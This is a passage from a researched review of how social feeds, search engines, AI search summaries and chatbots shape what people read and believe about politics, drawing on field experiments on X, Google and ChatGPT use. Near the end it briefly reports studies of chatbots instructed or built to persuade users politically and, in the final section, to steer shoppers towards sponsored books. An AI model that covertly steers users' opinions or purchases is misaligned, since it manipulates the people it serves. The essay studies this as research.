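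Ranking by predicted reactions also favoured anger. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked readers to judge tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and tweets from a chronological feed. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and its selection as a whole made readers feel worse about the other political side (0.17 standard deviations). Yet readers rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall (0.06 standard deviations, according to the 2023 preprint). These were reactions to single tweets and may not last until the next day.

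### Which opinions moved

Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people again after the seven weeks. The results are easiest to understand with all four groups side by side.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities (average score, 0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
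| Negative about President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on and people who switched it off both ended up much like those who had used it all along. Only the group that had the chronological feed throughout was different.

Random assignment makes two comparisons in this table reliable, one between the first two columns and one between the last two. Switching the algorithmic feed on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It also raised the share who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president by 7.4 points. Switching the feed off changed each measure by a point or less, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

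The researchers also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, which guards against picking out a few chance results from a long survey. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). That shift would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

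Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between the parties, and these estimates were precise. People did change their views on certain issues. Party loyalty usually takes years to form, but opinions about a new criminal case may still be unsettled enough to change in a summer.

The change seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions hardly changed, although the conservative share of the political posts they saw nearly doubled. In Zaller's terms, they received more conservative messages but didn't accept them. The researchers warn that their sample is too small to compare these subgroups reliably.

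### Accounts that remain after the algorithm is gone

To explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, Gauthier and colleagues looked at the accounts people followed. About half of the participants (2,387) shared their usernames. Among them, those who had switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm on had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts or news outlets.

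Suppose someone on the For you feed sees a funny post about immigration from an activist she has never heard of, and follows him. If she later goes back to the chronological feed, the algorithm will no longer select posts for her, but she will still see posts from the activist it showed her.

The browser extension provides a more direct test, because it saved each person's chronological feed even if they weren't using it. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher than among those who had never switched (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). This share hadn't differed between the groups before the experiment. So if the people who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen more posts from conservative accounts than before.

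This is why a switch-off test can understate an algorithm's influence. Let *a* be the average opinion in a group that has never used the algorithm, *b* the opinion after using it, and *c* the opinion after giving it up. Then

influence of the algorithm = *b* − *a*

result of a switch-off test = *b* − *c*

If the effect fades completely, *c* returns to *a* and the two comparisons give equal results. If it persists completely, *c* stays at *b* and the switch-off comparison shows no difference, however large the influence was. On Zelensky, the switch-off comparison shows a difference of 0.8 points and the switch-on comparison shows 7.4.

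Followed accounts may not be the only reason the effects persisted. Someone who has come to distrust Zelensky might keep that opinion for months without reading anything more about him. The increase in following was also fairly small compared with the changes in opinion. The paper says only that the mechanism helps explain the asymmetry.

The argument makes the null results from Meta's apps weaker evidence that feeds have no influence, but it doesn't show that those feeds influenced people. Even switching on X's algorithm had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties, one of the main outcomes in the Meta experiments. People who left Facebook altogether in 2020 also stopped seeing posts there from the accounts they followed, and their polarisation still hardly changed.

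Political posts also made up a far larger share of X than of Facebook in 2020. About half of the posts the extension saved were political, so the algorithm had much more political material to rank.

### About 600 people switched the algorithm on

The main result is less certain than the sample of 4,965 suggests, because only 1,206 participants started on the chronological feed and about half of them switched. The confidence interval for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice the estimate. Effects that only just reach statistical significance also tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. There is even less evidence on followed accounts, because only 556 people who started on the chronological feed shared their usernames.

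The null result for switching off is better supported, because that comparison had 3,759 people, enough to detect an effect as large as the one from switching on. If the two switches had equal and opposite effects, their estimates on the combined index would add up to about zero. The estimates were 0.124 for switching on and 0.017 for switching off, which add up to 0.141. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.05 for that sum, so the asymmetry is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

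The asymmetry could still come from differences between the people in the two groups. Participants had chosen their own starting feeds, and the quarter who had picked the chronological one were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics like these. But the experiment can't rule out that people who turn an algorithm off differ in ways a survey doesn't measure, such as wanting more control, and also react differently when it comes back on.

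Many of these people had probably used the For you feed before, since it was the default and they had to opt out. If its effects were permanent, switching it on again should have had less effect. Possible explanations are that the ranking had changed since they left, that they had left early, or that the effects do fade but take longer than seven weeks.

Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) claims more than the experiment showed when it reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. No group in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence for persistence comes from people who had already been using the algorithm for an unknown length of time before the study. The experiment could have tested persistence directly with a third group of chronological users who tried the For you feed for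 seven weeks and then switched back.

Noncompliance is a smaller problem. About 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. They had a small financial incentive to say so, but the extension recorded the setting directly, and 89% of the people who ran it were on their assigned feed. People who ignored their assignment would make the groups more alike, so the true effect of using the algorithm is probably somewhat larger than the estimate.

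The results come from one platform in one country between July and September 2023, when Musk had owned X for less than a year and wouldn't endorse Trump for another year. The four academics quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) all considered the study rigorous. One of them, Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the change in opinion was a by-product of amplifying engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative. In a country where the most engaging posts come from the left, the same system might move people to the left.

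### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a whole algorithm on changes many things at once. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of just one kind of post (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the For you feed before it appeared on the screen, so this experiment didn't need X's cooperation either.

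A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. During three days when the feed was left unchanged, about a third of the posts participants saw were political, and about a third of those were flagged, making up 10.6% of the whole feed.

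For the next seven days, the extension changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved the flagged posts so far down that exposure to them fell by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted flagged posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23%. Both experiments had control groups with unchanged feeds.

Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party, from 0 to 100. Piccardi and colleagues report these effects in the 2024 preprint:

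| | Change in exposure to hostile posts | Change in warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts moved down | −91% | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Posts added | +23% | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

These shifts of two points out of 100 took only a week. The researchers compare them to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, which makes them sound dramatic. The follow-up survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show how long the effect lasted. Participants also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

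Both confidence intervals come close to zero. Oddly, a 23% increase had about as much effect as a 91% reduction. Perhaps the posts inserted from other people's feeds were more striking, or the true effects differ and the study was too small to show it. Still, the effects in the two experiments went in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

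This result is compatible with Gauthier's finding that neither switch affected hostility, because the extension changed more of the content that causes hostility. It moved hostile posts down whoever had written them, including accounts the user had followed for years. Switching off the algorithm leaves those accounts in place, so a chronological feed can still contain many hostile posts. Piccardi's participants had to have feeds with at least 5% political content, so the effect on an average user may be smaller.

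The two groups in Piccardi's main comparisons didn't differ significantly in how long they spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. A company could apparently make this kind of change, even one that made the feed more hostile, without losing much activity, and most users wouldn't notice.

### How the ranking has changed since 2023

X has since changed the feed that both experiments tested. In January 2026, it released the code for a new ranking system built around a transformer (the type of model behind chatbots) that it had adapted from the language model Grok-1. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that the 2023 version used hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, such as whether a post contained an image and how many followers its author had. The new model relies mostly on what a user has liked, replied to and shared.

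That makes any political lean harder to find in the code. An outsider could read the old rule that boosted paid accounts and see what it did. If the new model ranks some accounts higher because of patterns in past behaviour, the effect is spread across its learned parameters. Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research considers the new release "less transparent than one might initially assume".

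X has also changed how much certain reactions count. In the 2023 documentation, a reply was worth 27 times as much as a like. The ranking weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

Replies matter because people often reply to things they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared posts from the feeds of 715 American users, collected in September and October 2024, with each person's answers to a questionnaire about values such as tolerance and tradition. The posts that the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with users' values, even though the accounts they followed tended to match them.

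*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) reports that Epstein's team traces this to replies, which made up only 6.8% of interactions. People mostly liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but argued in the replies to posts they didn't. If the system treats an angry reply as a strong sign of interest, it will show people more posts like the one they argued with. The pattern was stronger for Democrats, which could help explain why their For you feeds in 2023 had more conservative posts than their Following feeds, yet had so little effect on their opinions. But Epstein's study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch.

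Cutting the weight of replies should weaken this loop, although the effect depends on the other weights and on how well the model predicts each reaction. Nobody seems to have published an audit of real users' feeds since the new system arrived, so it isn't clear whether X's algorithmic feed still favours conservative posts or shows less than half as much news as a chronological feed.

X could probably answer part of that question from its own records. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code could label posts as left, right or neutral and log how many of each kind it had shown to each user. According to a comment in the code, the label was for measurement only, and nothing in the release used it for ranking. The logging was off by default, and it is unclear from the release whether X has turned it on.

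## Search engines and websites: how people reach news and politics

People reach news articles by typing a site's address, using a bookmark, clicking on a search result, following a link from Facebook or clicking on a headline on a portal such as MSN or Yahoo. Software helps select the article in all but the first two cases. Browsing panels can trace these routes, and they also show that people seldom visit news sites by any of them.

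### Routes to a news page

*Post Post-Broadcast Democracy* (Stier, Mangold and colleagues, 2022) uses the broadest of these panels, covering 136 million website visits by 7,775 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the UK and the US between March and June 2019. The researchers identified 556 news sites by hand, counted only visits of at least ten seconds, and checked which site each person had visited just before. People were more likely to go to a news site from a portal, a search engine, Facebook or Twitter than from most other sites or at the start of a session. They were least likely to do so from eBay, which the researchers included as a check because using it should not lead people to news.

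These results are probabilities that a visit leads to news, not shares of all news visits. Suppose 5% of 1,000 portal visits and 1% of 10,000 visits to ordinary sites lead to news (invented numbers). A portal visit is five times as likely to lead to news, but the ordinary sites lead to twice as many news visits. The method also misses delayed effects, such as someone seeing a headline on Facebook at lunch and going to the newspaper's site that evening.

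Stier and colleagues compared what each person did on a given day with their usual habits, to test whether these services add to people's news reading. On days when people used search engines twice as often as usual, they read 28% more news articles, from 24% more outlets. The increase was slightly larger for people with little interest in politics. Among the Americans, using these services didn't shift people's news further towards their own political side.

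*How social network sites and other online intermediaries increase exposure to news* (Scharkow, Mangold and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of two German panels, found much the same. Google had the largest and most consistent effect in both 2012 and 2018. People who used Twitter twice as often as usual in 2012 read 41% more news, though the effect was smaller in 2018. The average person in the 2018 panel made about 2.5 news visits a day, so an increase of 28% would be less than one extra visit. Scharkow and colleagues also concluded that stable habits do more to bring people to online news than unusually heavy use of these services.

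Comparing people with themselves rules out explanations based on lasting differences, such as education, but not those based on events. After an earthquake, people search more and read more news, and many would have gone straight to a news site if they had no search engine. The 28% is therefore closer to an attributed share than a causal one. Having more outlets also doesn't guarantee a wider range of views, since three newspapers may all print the same agency story.

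The route also matters for which side's news people read. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, used the same six-country records, with a text classifier to separate political articles from sport, weather and other news. Liberals and conservatives read the most similar political news when they arrived through portals. Their reading differed most when they came through search engines or went to a site directly, and Facebook and Twitter fell in between. Search seems to resemble direct navigation because people often use it to reach a site they already have in mind, for example by typing "fox news" into Google.

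### What Google shows and what people choose

To separate Google's choices from its users' choices, researchers need to know which results people saw but didn't click on. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) recorded this with a browser extension that saved the first page of results whenever a participant searched. The extension collected results from 276 Americans around the 2018 election and 459 around the 2020 election. The final version of the paper appeared in Nature in 2023, with smaller samples of 275 and 418, according to Northeastern University.

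The researchers compared the news sites in the search results, the sites people went to from those results, and all the news sites they visited by any route. They scored each site from −1 (only Democrats shared it on Twitter) to +1 (only Republicans did). The table gives the difference between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
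| Sites followed from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The gap in what people visited overall (0.134) was more than three times the gap in what Google showed them (0.037). On this scale, 0.134 is the distance between Fox News and Breitbart, and 0.037 is slightly more than the distance between the Washington Post and the New York Times.

Even the small gap in search results came largely from the users. Older people saw more right-leaning news, and people who searched for different things got different results. After accounting for age, other personal characteristics and search terms, Robertson and colleagues found no consistent relationship between party and the partisan news Google showed. Strong Republicans still followed more right-leaning results than independents. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found a similar pattern on YouTube, where far-right viewers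 chose videos further to the right than those YouTube recommended.

Unreliable news followed the same pattern. About 2% of search results pages contained at least one unreliable site in 2018, and 0.7% did in 2020. In both years, about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of visits to such sites. Exposure to them in search results was less concentrated, with 31% of participants accounting for 90% of it in 2018 and 25% in 2020. The researchers concluded that Google did little to lead people to unreliable news compared with "users' direct navigation to their preferred news sources" and links from elsewhere (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select into Echo Chambers When Searching Google Researchers Conclude*).

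This is strong evidence against a filter bubble in Google Search, but a comparison between parties can only detect influence that differs between them. If Google showed everyone the same three newspapers, the gap in the first row would be zero, even though Google had decided which newspapers people saw. That possibility is realistic, since a few news sources supplied a large part of Google's results in earlier audits summarised by *Novelty in News Search*, a study of results during the 2020 US elections. Robertson and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments suggesting that politically biased rankings can influence opinions.

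The study also covers only desktop computers and scores whole sites rather than individual articles. Its data predate the AI summaries that now appear above many search results.

### How little attention goes to news

News takes up a small part of people's media use, and politics takes up even less. The best-known estimate for all media comes from *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020), which combined national panels that recorded Americans' use of televisions, computers and phones from 2016 to 2018. Adults spent an average of 460 minutes a day on media, and news made up at most 14.2% of it. They spent about 54 minutes a day on television news and 9.7 minutes on online news. Online news made up 4.2% of their time online and about 2% of their total media time.

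The differences between age groups were large:

| | Television news, minutes a day | Online news, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 24 | 9 | 5 |
| All adults | 54 | 9.7 |
| Ages 55 and over | 94 | 13 |

Even these figures are generous. Allen and colleagues counted breakfast programmes, celebrity news, late-night comedy and all time spent on portals as news, and added an estimate for headlines people scrolled past in feeds and search results. The averages also hide how uneven online reading was. Among about 15,000 people whose television and desktop use were both recorded, 44% read no online news on their computers.

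In a newer analysis of the 2019 records, Mangold and colleagues estimated that the share of website visits that went to news ranged from 0.8% in the US to 2.7% in Spain. Stier and colleagues had estimated 0.5% to 1.6% from the same records, so the difference comes from how the two teams counted and modelled the visits. More than 85% of participants in each country visited a news site at least once in the three months, but at least half never spent more than two minutes on any single political article.

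In Zaller's terms, much of the public seldom receives political messages through news websites but may still receive them from television, friends or social media.

Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate that covers television, computers and phones together. Repeating the 2020 study would no longer work well, because its estimate of news in social feeds was based on the links people followed out of them. Links have since become rare in Facebook's feed, and the old method would miss almost all the news that people now watch as clips without leaving the app. The 14.2% is therefore a historical figure, and today's share could be higher or lower.

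### What people tell surveys

Surveys suggest that news plays a much larger part in people's lives. The Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, bases its annual *Digital News Report* on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In 2026, 54% said they got news from social media and video networks, compared with 51% for news organisations' own websites and apps, according to EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach*. Social and video networks ranked above both publishers' sites and television for the first time. AI chatbots were used for news each week by 10%.

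Social and video networks moved into first place without gaining users, because use of the two older routes fell faster. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026) gives the 2021 figures as 56% for social and video networks, and 63% and 64% for the two older routes.

People who use these networks seem to depend on them more. The share who called them their main source of news rose from 22% to 30% over the same five years. The share who watched news videos there rose by 14 percentage points to 69%, while the share who watched them on publishers' sites fell by 10 points to 23%. So recommender systems probably select more of people's news than they did in 2021, even though about as many people get news from these networks.

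Figures like 54% and 0.8% can both be right because the survey measures the share of people who see news, while the browsing logs measure the share of visits that go to news. In the survey, someone who saw one news clip counts as much as someone who watched fifty. In the logs, a person who reads one article among 200 other pages adds very little to the news share.

People also make mistakes in surveys. Mangold and colleagues point out that they exaggerate how much news they follow because following the news seems respectable. They also forget what they have read, particularly when they reached it through a search engine or social media, so surveys may be least reliable for the routes that algorithms control. Logs don't depend on memory, but they miss most of what people see in feeds and phone apps. Surveys are better than logs for tracking changes in the routes people use, but worse for measuring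 how much people use each one.

### Icons on a new browser tab

Typing an address looks like the one route that no algorithm can influence. A small trial suggests that even this depends on what is on the screen. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava (2018), in *New tab page recommendations cause a strong suppression of exploratory web browsing*, recruited 80 volunteers to install a browser extension that replaced the page Firefox shows when someone opens a new tab. For two months, the extension switched every five days between four versions of the page without telling them:

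- Firefox's usual icons, for sites the person visited often and recently
- icons for the sites they visited most
- icons for the sites they visited least
- a blank page.

The volunteers visited an average of 15% more distinct sites with a blank new-tab page than with the usual icons (the median increase was 12%). Icons for rarely visited sites had about the same effect as no icons. The researchers took the idea from memory experiments in which people who see some of the words on a list recall fewer of the others. Similarly, someone who opens a tab and sees icons for her email, her bank and a cricket site may be less likely to think of the museum site she looked at last month.

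The best evidence for this explanation comes from the addresses people typed. When the new-tab page was blank, people typed the addresses of rarely visited sites more often, and almost all of the increase came from addresses typed on that page. Little changed when people typed in a tab already showing another site, where the icons would not have been visible anyway.

The effect was small in absolute terms, at about 0.5% of all page visits. The paper's claim that the usual icons cut people's access to diverse sources by nearly 50% comes from a simulation. Bharadhwaj and Srivastava modelled a person moving at random between 20 imaginary sites in two clusters with few links between them, and the result depends on that layout. In the real trial, all 80 people visited more sites with the blank page. That uniformity is surprising because web browsing is so erratic, so the trial needs repeating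 on a larger scale. The trial also counted websites rather than points of view, and some of the additional sites may have been shops.

### Headlines written for the feed

Algorithms can also affect people who go straight to a newspaper's website, by changing what the newspaper publishes. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) describes how newsrooms created jobs to adapt to these algorithms. The New York Times appointed its first social media editor in 2009, and the Wall Street Journal set up a team in 2019 to help its articles rank well in search results. If an editor writes a headline to suit Facebook's ranking and also uses it on the newspaper's own site, readers who never open Facebook will see it.

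The Facebook and X trials couldn't detect this kind of influence, because everyone in them read headlines from the same newsrooms.

Shen looked for the effect by comparing the print and online headlines of the same articles in 11 American newspapers between 2017 and 2024. Each headline's slant score is based on phrases that one party uses more often than the other in Congress, and a negative score means the phrasing is more Democratic. One New York Times article had the online headline "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act", which scored −7.17. The print version, "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", scored zero. The measure is crude, since many readers would find "dismantling" more hostile than "repeal".

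Online headlines leaned further left on average, except at the Wall Street Journal, where they leaned further right. But the two versions had the same score in about 90% of some 406,000 pairs, usually because neither contained a partisan phrase. When the scores differed, the online version was further left 57% of the time.

To test whether Facebook was responsible, Shen compared the three weeks before and after the company announced, on 19 July 2022, that it had reduced political content in people's feeds. Before the announcement, each point of slant in a print headline was associated with a gap of 0.71 points between the print and online versions. Afterwards, the gap fell to 0.41 points. Views of the newspapers' posts dropped by about 27%, while comments and shares per view hardly changed, which suggests that Facebook's ranking had changed rather than readers' tastes.

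Shen interprets the narrower gap as newspapers toning down their online headlines once they no longer gained from slant, but another regression in the same draft makes that doubtful. Each point of slant in the print headline went with 0.34 points in the online version before the announcement and 0.62 after it. So where the print headline was partisan, the online one became more partisan and closer to it. Perhaps editors stopped rewriting headlines for the feed because it had become less rewarding. The announcement probably changed what they wrote, but these results are weak evidence that Facebook had been making headlines more partisan.

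The paper's most striking number, that algorithmic amplification accounts for roughly 90% of the extra slant in online headlines, comes from a model simulation. The model has readers, a recommendation algorithm and newspapers that decide whether to move each headline to the left, to the right or not at all. A post's appeal to a reader is

appeal = quality + *α*(*s* − *λ*)² − *β*(*s* − *μ*)²

where *s* is the slant of the post, *λ* is the newspaper's usual slant and *μ* is the reader's own position. Readers like posts that match their politics, but they also like surprises, such as a conservative-sounding headline from a liberal newspaper. The algorithm has similar preferences of its own and also values posts that it expects readers to react to. Fitted to Facebook data from before the 2022 change, the model implies that the algorithm made the effect of slant about three times as strong as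 readers' preferences alone would have.

Shen then changed the simulated algorithm and calculated how the newspapers would respond.

| Change to the simulated algorithm | Reduction in extra slant |
|---|---|
| Gives no weight of its own to slant | 90% |
| Gives no weight to expected reactions | 16% |
| Gives no weight to either | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the largest reduction possible in the model, not of all the slant in online news. The 100% in the last row follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. In the fitted model, newspapers value views but not comments or shares, and the algorithm determines all views, so newspapers have no reason to add slant once the algorithm stops rewarding it. Real newspapers also write for subscribers, home page visitors and people who find them through Google. The model leaves out these readers, and if they prefer slanted headlines,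 the 90% overstates Facebook's part.

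## Chatbots and AI search answers: systems that write what people read

A feed or a page of search results arranges things other people made. Someone scrolling through Facebook can see which newspaper wrote a headline and can keep scrolling to find items ranked lower. A chatbot writes the text itself, so the reader usually can't see which facts it left out.

Suppose a woman wants to know whether her town should build a bypass. A search engine gives her ten links, and even if she opens only one, she can see that the council, a local paper and a campaign group have all written about it. A chatbot gives her four paragraphs on traffic and cost. If they leave out the wetland along the route, she can't tell from the screen that anyone objected to the bypass because of it.

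Some answers draw on a live web search and link to pages. The system chooses both the pages and what to take from them. Often, though, it doesn't search. MediaPost reports that in data from Semrush, a marketing software company, the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search ranged from 15% to 66% and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. In the other sessions, the model presumably answered from its training, which leaves the reader no list of sources to check.

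### More than a billion users, a few minutes each

OpenAI said in September 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to the Serbian news report *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026). The investment research firm Sacra reports that an OpenAI product lead gave the same number in November and said it had been 1 billion two months earlier.

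These totals count someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. OpenAI doesn't seem to publish minutes per user, but it says people spend four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next-largest AI app.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) quotes OpenAI figures showing that about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. That is about 26 messages per user per week, or just under four a day. If we assume that writing a message and reading the reply takes one to two minutes, the average weekly user spent roughly four to seven minutes a day on ChatGPT. By comparison, American adults spent 460 minutes a day on all media in the 2016–2018 records that Allen and colleagues analysed.

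Panel data also suggest that AI tools' share is small. PPC Land reports that they accounted for less than 1% of desktop activity in late 2025, compared with about 10% for traditional search. But desktop panels miss most chatbot use. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that 83% of AI use worldwide, and 75% in the US, takes place in mobile apps.

Graphite also says that ChatGPT has 12% of search-related traffic in the US and 20% worldwide. The US figure is roughly consistent with "less than 1%", because search makes up a tenth of the total, and 12% of a tenth is about 1%. Chatbots can therefore have a noticeable share of search while taking up little of people's day.

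### How often people ask about politics

Zu used a language model to look for political content in 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found it in 3.9% of them.

| Source of the conversations | Number | Political |
|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to publication | 3,176,122 | 3.3% |
| A site for comparing chatbots | 991,075 | 3.9% |
| Conversations that users shared through public links | 129,337 | 18.7% |

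None of these is a random sample of chatbot users. The last figure is probably far too high for ordinary use, because people share conversations they think others will find interesting.

The broad definition of politics included tax, court rulings and help with government forms. Elections and voting came up in only 4.8% of the political conversations in the first collection, or about one in 600 of all its conversations.

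Zu checked the model's labels against 3,000 messages that people had coded by hand. The model found 92% of the political messages, but 23% of the messages it labelled political were not. It mislabelled 21% of the non-political messages in the test. At that error rate, it would have found politics in far more than 3.9% of conversations across the whole collection, so the test must have contained an unusual number of borderline cases. The true share of political conversations is probably somewhat below 3.9%, but the test doesn't show by how much.

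Most of the political messages were requests for help. About 65% asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing and 12% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9% expressed an opinion or argued. OpenAI's 2025 study of consumer use (Chatterji and colleagues) found a similar pattern across all subjects. Zu quotes it as finding that 49% of messages asked for an explanation or advice, 40% gave the chatbot a task and 11% expressed something.

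Surveys again produce larger numbers because they count people. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 British adults taken just after the July 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their vote. Asked separately about their sources over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 36% for social media.

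About half of those who had used chatbots this way thought the answers had influenced their perspective, and 40% reported some influence on their voting intentions, though most of that 40% were encouraged to vote at all rather than to vote a particular way. Both figures are self-reported, and people are poor judges of what influenced them.

### Summaries above the search results

Many people read AI-written answers without opening a chatbot, because Google now puts a summary called an AI Overview above many of its results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced a summary. Around six in ten people saw at least one that month, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

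By early 2026, the share of searches showing an AI summary had risen to 42% in another group of Americans, described below. Marketing firms often give higher figures. Xponent21's *Google AI Overviews Clear 60%* (2025) reports 60% for November 2025, but that is a share of 8,000 chosen search terms. Such a list can give a rare question as much weight as "facebook", a term people search for constantly that hardly needs a summary.

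In the March 2025 data, people clicked on a search result on 8% of the pages with a summary and 15% of those without. They clicked on a source cited in the summary only 1% of the time. They ended their browsing session after 26% of the pages with a summary and 16% of those without. Google tends to show summaries for longer queries and for questions, and people might have been less likely to click on a result after those searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a difference, but they don't claim that the summaries caused it.

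A field experiment has since shown that they do reduce clicks. Agarwal (2026) describes a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for randomly chosen users. The trial had 1,065 American participants and ran for two weeks in January and February 2026, according to Entireweb, which also reports these results:

| | Summary removed | Summary shown |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.61 | 0.38 |
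| Searches with no click | 54% | 72% |

Agarwal puts the reduction in unpaid clicks at 39.8%, slightly more than these numbers imply. Clicks on advertisements and the number of searches didn't change. More than 95% of the people whose summaries disappeared didn't notice.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a widely quoted estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a public website. The experiment suggests that most of these searches would have ended without a click even if there were no AI summaries, perhaps because the person only wanted a quick fact, such as a football score. If summaries appear on 42% of searches and raise the no-click share there by 18 points, they add about 8 points to the share across all searches (0.42 × 18).

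For those 8 points, a summary written by software replaced a visit to a page written by someone else. The experiment doesn't show how carefully people read the summary or whether it changed their beliefs.

AI answers don't necessarily narrow what people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a randomised trial at The Washington Post in late 2024. Of 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's site, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five articles. The paper concludes that the answers spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased the information they had in common. But every article came from the same newspaper, so the trial didn't test what happens when an AI system chooses between publishers.

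### What people learn from a chatbot

Luettgau and colleagues also tested whether using a chatbot leaves people worse informed than searching the web. In the main trial, 1,147 British participants rated true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale. They then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the claims again.

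Researching claims helped people tell true ones from false ones. It widened the gap in agreement between them by roughly 0.4 points on the seven-point scale (0.26 in the study's units, where 0.67 is about one point; 95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). Using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed this improvement by 0.02 in the same units (−0.09 to 0.13), a difference the researchers had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, and search engine users in about 20.

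This is good evidence that chatbots were no worse than search for these topics, but it doesn't rule out that they influence opinions. Researching the topics moved people's political views in a progressive direction by 0.23, almost equally with either tool. The chatbots may have relied on much the same facts as the websites.

In a second trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to support the user's existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on people's beliefs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes much larger, later experiments on chatbots built to change political views.

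The trials used older models, mostly without live web search, and assigned people topics to research. All four topics are widely covered, so an important omission would have been easier to notice than in an answer about a local bypass. There is also some contrary evidence from Jaidka and Furniturewala, who conclude in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching for news through a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women, although they found more partisan bias in Google News.

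### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

The clearest measurement of how much a chatbot can influence people through its choice of words comes from a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, three American (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and two Chinese (DeepSeek and Qwen).

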